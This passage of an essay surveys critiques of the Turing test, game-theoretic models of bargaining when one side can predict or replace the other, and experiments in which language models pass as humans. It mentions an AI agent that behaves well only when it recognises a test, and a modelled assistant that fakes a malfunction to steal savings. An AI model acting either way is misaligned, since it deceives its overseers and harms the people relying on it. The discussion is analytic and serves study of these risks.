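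The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford raise a related problem about method in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They point out that psychology students learn never to design an experiment whose aim is to find nothing. If interrogators cannot tell the witnesses apart, the machine may be intelligent, or the interrogators may have asked the wrong questions. Judges' standards also change. ELIZA struck some people as quite human when it first appeared, but at the Loebner competition, a contest for chatbots that began in 1991, judges recognized many programs as machines at the first hint of a resemblance to ELIZA.

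The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that no single game has to settle the matter. Each success should raise our confidence that the machine is intelligent, especially if the game was long and the interrogator skilled. A string of later failures can lower that confidence. On this view, a pass never proves intelligence, and anyone who reports one should also report who asked the questions and for how long.

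### Intelligent witnesses who would lose

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the test is too hard. In his view, people's answers depend on many associations that they pick up unconsciously from their culture and from experiencing life as humans do. In examples given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected English speakers in the developed West to agree that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal, that "Flugly" is a good name for a teddy bear, and that a pen is better as a weapon than a grand piano is as a wheelbarrow. Such questions would expose a machine without a human history, however intelligent it was. French concluded that the test can detect only intelligence shaped by human culture, which makes it "virtually useless" as a test of intelligence in general.

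French also suggested timing the witnesses' responses, because people recognise a word faster if a related word comes just before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the test hides the witnesses to exclude such clues, and that an experimenter could hide the response times as well. It also doubts that people agree as much as French thought, and gives the example of someone who considers "Flugly" a terrible name for a teddy bear because it resembles a rude word from their college days.

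They add that a machine able to learn might acquire the same associations as a child. Language models strengthen this reply because they learn from text written by people who had childhoods, and that text contains much of what French had in mind. But few interrogators would think to ask his questions, so a machine can pass an ordinary test without showing that it could answer them.

Turing's example of a man trying to pass as a machine shows that failing the test would prove little, even if French is right that machines would fail. In *What does the Turing test really mean?* (2009), the economist Tyler Cowen and the autism researcher Michelle Dawson treat this as a central message of Turing's paper and argue that many intelligent adults would fail the test. Some autistic people, for example, might not follow the social conventions behind a question, and judges might find their answers odd.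 Cowen and Dawson also mention Cynthia Clay, who failed a Turing test because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

Cowen and Dawson connect their claim that intelligent people can fail the test to Turing's life. He was gay at a time when Britain prosecuted gay men, his school reports described him as a problem for any community, and a BBC producer complained about his hesitant speech. They read his paper as partly a warning against dismissing or persecuting minds that are hard to categorise. This is speculative, and they acknowledge that Turing never wrote about people failing his test. Their claim does not depend on this reading.

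When judges expect strange answers from the human, strange answers don't help them identify the machine. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from real patients with paranoid schizophrenia. Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a boy writing in a foreign language, also gave judges a reason to expect strange answers.

### Deception as a goal

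Hayes and Ford argued that researchers should stop trying to pass the test because the attempt was harming their field. To win, a machine must talk sensibly, monitor the impression it is making, defend itself against suspicion and hide anything it does better than a person. One winner of the Loebner competition sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford concluded that researchers who pursued this goal would end up building "an artificial con artist". They would also have to disown many useful programs, which are often valuable because they are not like people.

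Critics of the Turing test have compared AI to flight. Early inventors gave their machines beaks, feathers and flapping wings, which was reasonable when nobody knew how birds flew. Progress came when engineers stopped copying birds and worked on power, lift and stability as separate problems. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but they cannot land on a branch, so none would pass a Turing test for flight.

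Hayes and Ford also complained that the test cannot measure partial success. They thought a man who failed to sound like a woman in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this depends on how many questions he answers. If each answer has a one in ten chance of giving him away, his chance of going undetected is 59 per cent over five answers and 12 per cent over twenty. Researchers can also measure gradual progress by reporting a win rate over many games. A more lasting difficulty, raised by Shieber, is that engineers cannot tell from a failure what is wrong with the machine.

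Later events only partly support Hayes and Ford. Developers built today's language models without trying to win the imitation game, but they trained them to predict what people write, which is closer to imitating people than the Wright brothers' work was to imitating birds. Hayes and Ford also suspected that human conversation might always be too subtle for computers. This has turned out to be wrong, at least for short conversations.

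They also asked why anyone would want a machine that could pass the test. They wrote that human intelligence is not in short supply and that we already have "well-proven ways of making more". They thought a truly human-like program would be nearly useless. This overlooks employers who want to replace a worker and negotiators who want to rehearse an offer.

In *Intelligence is not deception*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar (2025) asks why we should connect intelligence with deception at all. Many birds pretend to be injured to distract predators, and biologists usually regard this as instinct. A machine might also be intelligent but unable to impersonate a person, and most developers have good reason to make their machines easy to identify. If so, deception is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. A defender of the test can answer that the bird has one trick for one situation,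 whereas a witness in the imitation game has to keep up the pretence on any subject the interrogator chooses. Pantsar's point is strongest against short tests, where a machine can fool the interrogator largely by playing a well-chosen character.

Pantsar proposes a different test, in which researchers would introduce an AI system into an online community, perhaps of mathematicians, without telling the members. The system would write and discuss papers as they do. It would pass if it contributed actively for a couple of years and nobody recognised it as a machine. Developers would train the system to do good mathematics rather than to seem human. Pantsar admits that it would still need a false identity, with a name, an email address and possibly a university affiliation.

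This test removes much of the reason to fake mistakes, but it also removes the suspicious interrogator, and people who have no reason to look for a machine may easily miss one. It also keeps some of the old bias, because a system that worked far faster or better than its colleagues might fail if they noticed.

### Understanding and the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a computer could give perfect answers without understanding anything. He imagined himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, so he identifies the symbols only by their shapes and uses the rules to choose which ones to hand back in response to those he receives. He doesn't know that the people outside are giving him stories and questions. One story might describe a man who storms out of a restaurant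 after getting a burnt hamburger, and the question might be whether he ate it. In time, Searle's answers become as good as a native speaker's.

Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. This conclusion applies to every possible program, so it goes further than Block's argument. Block objected to one kind of processing, and allowed that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own.

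The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. If his critics said that a second subsystem in his head understood Chinese, he would reply that this subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

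This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. Someone might doubt that, because a person who followed the rules of Turing's paper machine without knowing what they were for would still be producing real chess moves. The two sides disagree about whether understanding can arise in the same way, so the thought experiment does not settle the question. The scale of the example may also mislead us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an estimate by Frank Tipler that anyone who simulated a human brain by hand would have to consult more than 100 million books in 100 seconds.

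Pantsar accuses Searle of "meat chauvinism", the dogma that only biological systems can be intelligent. Searle, however, wrote that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but that it could not get those powers just by running a program.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could accept Searle's conclusion and still trust the Turing test, as long as no computer could pass it. This position is harder to hold now that some computers have passed short versions, because anyone who agrees with Searle has to say that those versions, at least, give the wrong result. The argument matters less to people outside the room. For example, a tenant who negotiated a lease with the room in Chinese would pay the same rent whether or not anything inside understood the language.

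### Breadth and hidden ability

In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. He argued that winning the imitation game is only one ability, while thinking involves many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that conversation takes many abilities, including memory, simple arithmetic, and some knowledge of games and politics. It calls it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the game and bad at everything else.

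A machine's abilities can be much more uneven than a person's. Rapaport quotes a correspondent who asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for an anagram of "threads" around the start of 2024. It offered "struther", which is not a word and contains a "u" that "threads" lacks. When he objected, it apologised and offered "struther" again. The same program could write six pages on the origins of the Russian Revolution that he found hard to tell from a person's work. A person who can write that essay can nearly always find "hardest" in "threads", or at least see that "struther" is wrong. Interrogators who infer one ability from another are relying on experience with people, which may not carry over to machines.

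Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made a stronger case for breadth in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He pointed out that developers train a language model to predict the actual next word in texts by an enormous number of people, not just to write something a person might have written. Predicting those texts can be harder than writing them. For example, someone can multiply the primes 89 and 97, then write down 8,633 followed by the two primes. An imitator can produce a similar line by choosing two other primes, but a predictor that has seen only 8,633 has to work out its factors. Similarly, a predictor has to foresee experimental results that scientists only had to report.

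Yudkowsky's argument shows that learning to predict people does not limit a machine to their level. A copy of one person can do no more than that person, but a system that predicts physicists, lawyers and poets needs some of the knowledge each of them has, and more knowledge would improve its predictions. The argument does not show how capable any real model is. Yudkowsky did not expect models to factorise very large numbers, and a model can score fairly well by spreading probability across several likely words.

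Abilities beyond any person's would not help a machine win the imitation game. A machine that solved a famous open problem in mathematics during the conversation would lose immediately. To win, it would have to hide that ability, as Turing expected machines to do with arithmetic. A win is therefore evidence of a minimum level of ability, but a machine can lose by being either too capable or not capable enough.

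### What a pass means now

Rapaport thinks it is a mistake to ask whether machines have passed "the" Turing test, because the answer depends on the judge. Judges he calls credulous have a friendly conversation, notice nothing wrong and treat the machine as intelligent. Incredulous judges are experts who probe for weaknesses. He thinks language models have passed with the general public but not with experts. He lists eighteen things an incredulous judge might look for, including concern for truth, a model of the world, and the ability to make plans and act without a prompt. He warns that the list may date quickly. Parts of it already have, since AI agents now plan and carry out long software tasks.

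Rapaport compares the test to a television cooking contest. The winner is whoever the judges prefer, so a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down an excellent dish. He concludes that the test was always about how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, not about what intelligence is. This reading fits Turing's remarks about the observer's state of mind, but it makes the test less useful to anyone who wants to know what the machine can do.

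Rapaport stretches the idea of passing the Turing test too far when he applies it to internet searches. Google often puts an AI-written summary above its results, and he says that users who accept the summary have implicitly judged it to be as good as a knowledgeable person's answer. But accepting an answer shows trust, and people also trust railway timetables without taking them for human.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more sceptical. In her 2024 *Science* essay, *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence*, she argued that fluent conversation is not conclusive proof of general intelligence, and compared it to chess. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, but changed their minds after a computer that could do nothing else beat the world champion. Rapaport cites her essay as evidence that educated opinion had not yet accepted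 that machines had passed. Jones and Bergen published their results after her essay, but her argument would also apply to a machine that had passed.

Rapaport thinks that people believe language models too easily, and that this is a social problem whether or not the models are really intelligent. He advises readers to be sceptical of what a machine tells them, as they should be with other people. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's summary described him as an American actor and comedian who was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was impressed until he checked and found that the summary had combined two men with the same name.

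## What a bargainer gains by predicting or replacing the other side: formal models

Economists and game theorists have modeled how much a bargainer can gain by predicting or replacing the other side, and who loses as a result. In some models, the predictable side also gains. The figures follow from each model's assumptions, so they can show how an advantage arises but not how common it is.

### Pricing for a predictable buyer

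A seller has one item that costs nothing to supply. The seller names one price, which the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer's reservation value, the most they would pay, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the buyer knows this value.

A buyer accepts a price p if the item is worth at least p to them, which has a probability of (100 − p)/100, so the seller expects p × (100 − p)/100. This is highest at a price of 50, which gives 25, while prices of 40 and 60 both give 24. Half of all buyers accept 50 and gain 25 on average, so a buyer who doesn't yet know their own value can expect to gain 12.5. If every sale went through, the two sides would have 50 to share on average. The remaining 12.5 is lost because buyers who value the item at less than 50 don't buy it.

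Now suppose the seller has a rough model of the buyer that predicts only which half of the range the value lies in. For the upper half, the best price is still 50, because everyone in that half accepts it and a higher price would lose more in missed sales than it brought in. The seller gets 50 and the buyer gains 25 on average. For the lower half, the original problem repeats at half the size, so the best price is 25, and the seller expects 12.5 and the buyer 6.25. Since the two halves are equally likely, the seller expects 31.25 overall and the buyer 15.625. Both expect more than they did without the model, and no buyer is worse off, because those above 50 pay the same price as before and those between 25 and 50 now buy the item for less than they value it.

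With a perfect emulation of the buyer, the seller can try out prices on the copy and charge the highest one it accepts. Every sale goes through, with an expected gain of 50 for the seller and 0 for the buyer.

The buyer's gain disappears long before the prediction is perfect. A seller who knows which quarter of the range the value lies in will charge 75, 50, 25 or 12.5, from the top quarter to the bottom. Buyers in the top quarter then pay 75 instead of 50.

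| What the seller knows | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Lost in missed sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Which half | 31.25 | 15.625 | 3.125 |
| Which quarter | 39.06 | 10.16 | 0.78 |
| The exact value | 50 | 0 | 0 |

How the seller's information groups buyers matters as much as how detailed it is. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved in 2015 that the right grouping can produce almost any split of the gains from trade. According to the summary in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (2026), the only limits are that the buyer gets at least zero, the seller gets at least what a single price would earn, and the two together get no more than the total available. In the example, one grouping would raise the buyer's gain to 25 and another would leave the buyer with nothing, with the seller at 25 either way. The choice of grouping often belongs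 to a third party, such as a platform that decides which facts about customers its sellers may use.

*Third Degree Price Discrimination Under Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) models a seller who faces two types of buyer and must pay to tell them apart. Buyers gain nothing if the information is free, because the seller learns everything, or if it is too expensive, because the seller charges everyone the high price. At costs in between, buyers gain because the seller learns enough to offer some of them a lower price. Cheap emulation of buyers could therefore remove a benefit they get from imperfect market research.

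*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) found that whether buyers benefit from controlling their own data depends on what they can disclose. If a buyer facing a single seller can only reveal their exact value or stay silent, disclosure never helps them. It can even hurt buyers, because the seller may take silence as a sign of a high value, and buyers then reveal their values to avoid the highest price. A buyer who can prove that their value lies within a range does better. In the example, buyers could sort themselves into groups with values of 50 to 100, 25 to 50, 12.5 to 25 and so on. The seller's best price for each group is the lowest value in it, so everyone buys. On average, the buyer then gains about 16.7 and the seller 33.3.

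Perfect prediction lets the seller take the whole gain only because there is one seller, who makes the only offer. If the buyer made the offer and knew that the item cost the seller nothing, they could offer next to nothing and keep nearly all the gain, however predictable they were. A second seller with the same item would also push the price down. Ali and his co-authors found that when sellers compete, even all-or-nothing disclosure can help buyers, because a buyer with no strong preference between two sellers can prove it and make them compete harder. The example also assumes that the buyer accepts any price below what the item is worth to them. A buyer who can change how they respond to such prices has a defence even against a perfect emulation.

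### Replacing the other side

A machine that can do a worker's job affects the worker's wage even if the employer never switches it on. The standard way to calculate the effect is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including that no other deal would be better for both sides and that bargainers in identical positions get the same.

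Suppose a worker and an employer can produce 100 together. The worker's outside option, what they would get elsewhere, is 20, and the employer's is 0. At a wage of w, the product of their gains is (w − 20) × (100 − w). This product is largest at a wage of 60, where it is 1,600, compared with 1,500 at a wage of 50 or 70. In effect, each side first takes its outside option, and they split the remaining 80 equally.

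Suppose the employer could now earn 70 with a machine that emulates the worker. Only 10 remains to split after the outside options, so the worker gets 20 + 5 = 25 and the employer gets 75. The worker is as productive as before and still has the job, but the wage has fallen by more than half. If the machine could earn the employer more than 80, nothing would remain to split and the worker would have to leave.

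Economists disagree about whether an outside option belongs in this formula. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that a threat to leave should affect the deal only if the bargainer would really leave. Suppose the two sides take turns making offers, are equally patient and earn nothing while they argue. They would split the 100 equally, and the worker's outside option of 20 would make no difference, because the worker would not give up 50 to get 20. A machine worth 40 to the employer would make no difference either, although in Nash's formula it would cut the wage from 60 to 40. A machine worth 70 would still matter, because the employer would leave rather than accept 50, so the worker would have to let the employer have 70 and keep only 30. In the experiment, this approach predicted the outcomes well compared with the conventional formula.

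The right calculation depends on what happens during the dispute. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that alternating offers give nearly the same result as Nash's formula when the bargainers are under very little pressure to settle, provided the modeller chooses the no-deal payoffs correctly. If the machine can do the work throughout a strike, or if talks might collapse and leave the employer with the machine, the 70 belongs in the formula. The threat is weaker if the machine would take a year to install.

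Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found evidence that the threat of automation lowers wages even where firms have not adopted the technology. The study used the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, and an index of how easily each job could be automated. The effect was larger in labour markets with more union activity, which fits a bargaining explanation, since workers who have won a larger share of the surplus have more to lose. But jobs that are easy to automate may differ from others in ways that also affect pay.

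Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built the threat of automation into a model of the US economy. In their model, a firm that fails to hire someone can automate the position later, so an empty position is worth more and the firm can hold out for a lower wage. The option to automate also gives firms a reason to create more positions, so employment can rise or fall. Leduc and Liu compared industries over two decades and found that when computing equipment became cheaper, real wages and unemployment both fell more in the industries most exposed to automation.

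Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of substitutability, which suggests that its results might help to estimate the employer's 70. In the 2025 version of their paper, they claim only that the models they tested could stand in for people in the parts of a job that consist of short conversations. A five-minute game does not show whether a machine can process a refund or remember a customer from last month. Many employers also don't need a machine that passes as a person. If customers accept an answer they know comes from a machine, the machine can replace the clerk even if it fails every Turing test. The test is most relevant to work in which the other party must believe they are dealing with a person, including most confidence tricks and some honest jobs.

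Machines can also raise a worker's wage. If a machine increases what the worker and employer produce together from 100 to 150, but is useless without the worker, the wage in Nash's formula rises from 60 to 85. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, based his case against building human-like machines on the difference between machines that complement workers and machines that replace them. He argued that people keep their bargaining power as long as they are needed for production, and lose it when machines become good substitutes. Knowledge in a machine, unlike knowledge in a worker's head, can be bought and concentrated among a few owners. Turing had described the same loss in 1947, but Brynjolfsson also considered who would own the machine. He thought a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely, but that people no longer needed for production would be in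 a weak position if the owners later decided against sharing.

Brynjolfsson also reported that he, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had examined 950 occupations and found many in which machine learning could do some of the tasks, but none in which it could do all of them. That research predates today's AI agents, but a machine that does only part of a job still gives the employer a smaller outside option than one that does all of it, because somebody has to do the rest.

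### How a predictable bargainer can gain

Predictability can also be an advantage, because a bargainer who has made a firm decision wants the other side to know it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is the limit achieves little, since any buyer would say so. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost them $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

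Schelling argued more generally that bargaining power can come from "the power to bind oneself", but only if the other side can see the commitment. He noted that the seller might find the third party and pay them a little to cancel the bet. If the seller has already made a similar commitment to accept no less than $19,000, the sale fails, even though both sides would have preferred any price between their two limits to no sale.

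Commitment also changes the pricing example. A perfect emulation predicts the buyer's replies, which may not reflect how much they value the item. If a buyer values the item at 80 but has made a binding commitment to refuse any price above 30, the emulation will refuse 31, so the seller's best price is 30. The seller's ability to predict helps here because the buyer doesn't have to prove the commitment.

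Computer programs can make this kind of commitment visible, since other programs can read them. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Tennenholtz had each player submit a program that can read the other's before choosing. His program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits it and the other submits anything else, his program defects and the other player gets at most 1.

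Neither player can gain by changing programs, and Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The method relies on one program reading another as text, as Turing's universal machine does. Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, the same method can support any outcome the players could reach, as long as each gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff.

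His program is fragile, however, because it defects against an otherwise identical program with one extra space. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what the opponent's program does instead of to its text. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

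Without the small chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would simulate each other endlessly. With a 5 per cent chance of stopping at every level, the chain ends after about twenty levels on average. The program at the innermost level cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move, and cooperation passes back through each level to the real game. Against Oesterheld's program, one that always defects gets 5 in one game out of twenty and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, while a cooperative program would get 3.

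Real software is rarely short enough for this kind of exact analysis. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests having language models read other agents' programs and estimate what they will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Guessing would also have produced many right answers to a yes-or-no question, but the small drop suggests that the models were following the logic of the code. When language models wrote programs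 to play against each other, those told to use deception did not do much better than their opponents.

### Paying to simulate

In a program equilibrium, both sides can read each other's programs at no cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other and must pay to do so. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If Bobble cooperates, the two share a profit of $50,000. If Bobble cheats, its assistant pretends to malfunction and takes all $150,000. Alice expects Bobble to cheat and declines the offer, so neither gains anything.

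Bobble then lets Alice see part of the assistant's code. For $7,000, she can hire a programmer to run it in isolation and find out what it will do. Alice would rather save the $7,000 if she could be sure of Bobble, and Bobble would cheat if it could be sure that she wasn't checking. The result is a balance in which both sides act partly at random:

- Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. Checking then saves Alice an average loss of 7 per cent of $100,000, which is exactly what it costs.
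- Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Cheating then earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is exactly what it earns by cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. Bobble benefits from being open to inspection because it would otherwise have no customer. If checking became cheaper, Alice would still check five times in six, but Bobble would cheat less. Cheap simulation can provably make both sides better off whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. It doesn't guarantee this, because Alice and Bobble could also remain in the original outcome, where Alice walks away because Bobble would cheat.

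In other games, simulation helps only one side or harms both. When one player's gain is the other's loss, as in guessing a number the other has chosen, only the simulator can benefit. In another example, two people could start a successful business together, but one of them would have to protect the profit with a four-letter password. If the other can simulate that person, they can learn the password and steal the money, so the business never starts. Both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

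The ability to simulate the other player can even harm the simulator. The paper gives a game in which the simulator would normally get 2 and the other player 1. If the other player knows their move will be predicted, they can switch to one where the simulator's best reply gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. *When Public Information Helps Consumers* (2026) proves the standard pricing result that more information never hurts a single seller, who can always ignore it, but this result concerns buyers who don't change their behaviour in response to the seller being better informed. A player who knows they will be predicted can commit to a position, as Schelling's buyer did.

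These results assume that the simulation is perfect and predicts even random choices. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption about random choices, and the benefit in the basic trust game disappeared. In their version, Alice gains $20,000 if a robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it cheats, and simulation reveals only how often the robot cheats. She will trust a robot that cooperates 84 per cent of the time, because she gains $800 on average, so the robot's owner has no reason to offer a more honest one. But simulation costs $2,000 in this version, which is more than she gains, so she stops checking and no longer trusts the robot.

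Giving Alice a cautious option restores some of the benefit. Suppose she can put the money somewhere that earns less but is harder to steal from, and the robot cannot tell which option she has chosen. The owner can now persuade her to trust the robot fully only if it cooperates about 88 per cent of the time. At that level she gains enough to pay for the check.

### Who can simulate whom

Software is much easier to simulate than people. Anyone with a copy of a bargaining program can run it a thousand times from the same starting point, try a different opening offer each time, and then use the best one in the real negotiation. A person can't be reset like this and tends to notice repeated opening offers. A company that wants to predict a person therefore has to build a model from records of what that person has bought, written or agreed to, and only experiments can show how accurate such models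 are.

Access to a program's replies is less useful than access to its code, as Turing's number program on the Manchester computer illustrated. Many commercial language models are available only through their developers' services. Someone bargaining with an AI agent might rehearse against the same model, but they wouldn't know the other side's private instructions to it. The developer can see more than either side. A large firm with good records may therefore be able to model its customers more easily than they can model it, even if both use AI.

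An AI agent that acts for someone can show its code to prove that it will keep a promise, which no person can do with their brain. People can instead sign contracts and rely on courts, and some writers have proposed giving AI systems contract rights of their own. Kovařík and his co-authors pointed out that showing the code is not enough, because the owner might supply fake code or change the program afterwards. The simulation also has to look real to the agent, because an agent that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests. Kovařík and his co-authors expected this to become harder to prevent as agents grow more capable.

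### Defences and their costs

A bargainer who does not want to be predictable can keep their information secret. In the pricing example, buyers keep an average of 12.5 if the seller has no information about them, and nothing if the seller has perfect information. But secrecy prevents a seller from offering a price of 25 to the buyers who value the item at 40. The other side may also draw conclusions from silence, and a company that hides its code gives Alice no reason to trust it. Secrecy can make commitment harder too. Schelling observed that a union can stake its reputation on a wage demand only if other employers will find out whether it gave in.

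Random choice is a complete defence in some games. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, using a source of chance that nobody can predict, loses nothing if an opponent knows their method. A random password would similarly protect the business in the earlier example. In bargaining, random refusal protects a buyer only if they can commit to it. Suppose a buyer who values an item at 80 always accepts a price of 40, but accepts 60 only three times in five. Asking 60 would then bring the seller 36 on average, so the seller does better by asking 40, provided the buyer also refuses other high prices often enough. If the seller asks 60 anyway, the buyer has to turn down a gain of 20 two times in five. They will be tempted to accept, and a seller whose emulation of the buyer includes that temptation will ask for more than 40.

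An agent can provide that commitment. Schelling's example was a buyer's representative whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The representative cannot go higher, so the seller gains nothing by pressing. An AI agent with a fixed limit could do the same for an ordinary customer, and would also hide the customer's hesitations from the seller. But the customer loses flexibility. If the agent's limit is 30 and the seller cannot go below 35, a customer who would have paid 80 goes without. And if thousands of customers use the same agent, a seller can get a copy, practise on it, and then have to guess only each customer's limit.

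## Experiments in which machines try to pass as people

In most experiments on imitation, the machine has to convince a stranger that it is human. This is easier than imitating a particular person. A seller rehearsing a negotiation, for example, needs a program that answers as one particular buyer would.

### The chatbot contests

The best-known public trial was the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019. The program that judges found most human won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), the organisers also offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that fooled half the judges in a three-party game, and a gold medal and $100,000 to any machine that passed a harder version, which required a robot body. The organisers tried games lasting from 5 to 25 minutes, but no program won the silver or gold medal.

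The bronze medal in Hugh Loebner's contest went to the best program entered, even if the judges recognised every machine. The contest therefore ranked chatbots without showing whether any of them came close to passing. Biever (2023), in *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail*, reports that it ended because Loebner, the businessman who paid for it, had died and the money had run out.

Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a foreign boy, supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014 at an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. The organisers did not test a much cruder program playing the same character, so nobody could tell how much of Goostman's 33 per cent score came from the program's skill and how much from the judges' patience with a foreign boy.

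### Three-party games with language models

Unlike the contests, Jones and Bergen's experiments had several hundred interrogators, a crude program for comparison and hypotheses registered in advance. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

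The two conversations appeared in what looked like an ordinary messaging app, and the interrogator sent the first message in each. Messages could be no longer than 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not reveal which witness was the machine. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, interrogators chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The 1,023 games in the analysis lasted a median of 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation.

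OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played some games with the persona prompt and others with the simpler one. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played only with the simpler prompt. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, from Jones and Bergen's study and from a later study with longer games.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
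| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in nearly three out of four games. Every machine did worse against the students than against the Prolific group. The students could ask each other about campus slang and places to eat, and they asked more questions about logic and mathematics. But they were more accurate with almost every kind of question, so their choice of questions doesn't fully explain why they did better. They still picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69 per cent of games.

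The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, to 73 per cent. The simpler prompt had already told the model what the game was and what it had to achieve, so the model's difficulty was in working out how a convincing person would behave. Bergen makes this point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take. The higher win rate is therefore partly due to whoever wrote the prompt.

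Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the pass. ELIZA also depends on instructions a person wrote, and developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. That is a fair reply if the question is whether a machine can stand in for a person, since anyone who wants to deceive strangers can write a prompt too. It is less convincing if the question is whether the machine is intelligent, because an intelligent witness would already understand what other people expect.

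In a preliminary study, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts with seven language models, and they kept the persona prompt and two of the models because these did best. Their results show how well a carefully chosen combination can do, and a model with a typical prompt would probably do worse.

### Proving that people cannot tell the difference

Jones and Bergen wanted to show that interrogators could not tell machine from human. Researchers usually try to show the opposite, that two things differ. They start by assuming no difference and reject that assumption if the data would be very unlikely under it. Failing to reject it is only weak evidence that no difference exists. A win rate near 50 per cent could result from excellent imitation, from interrogators clicking at random, or from too few games to reveal a real gap.

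Among the students, LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games, or 45 per cent, which does not differ significantly from 50 per cent. But with so few games, the usual margin of error allows for a true win rate anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent. At 36 per cent, interrogators would correctly identify the machine in almost two-thirds of games.

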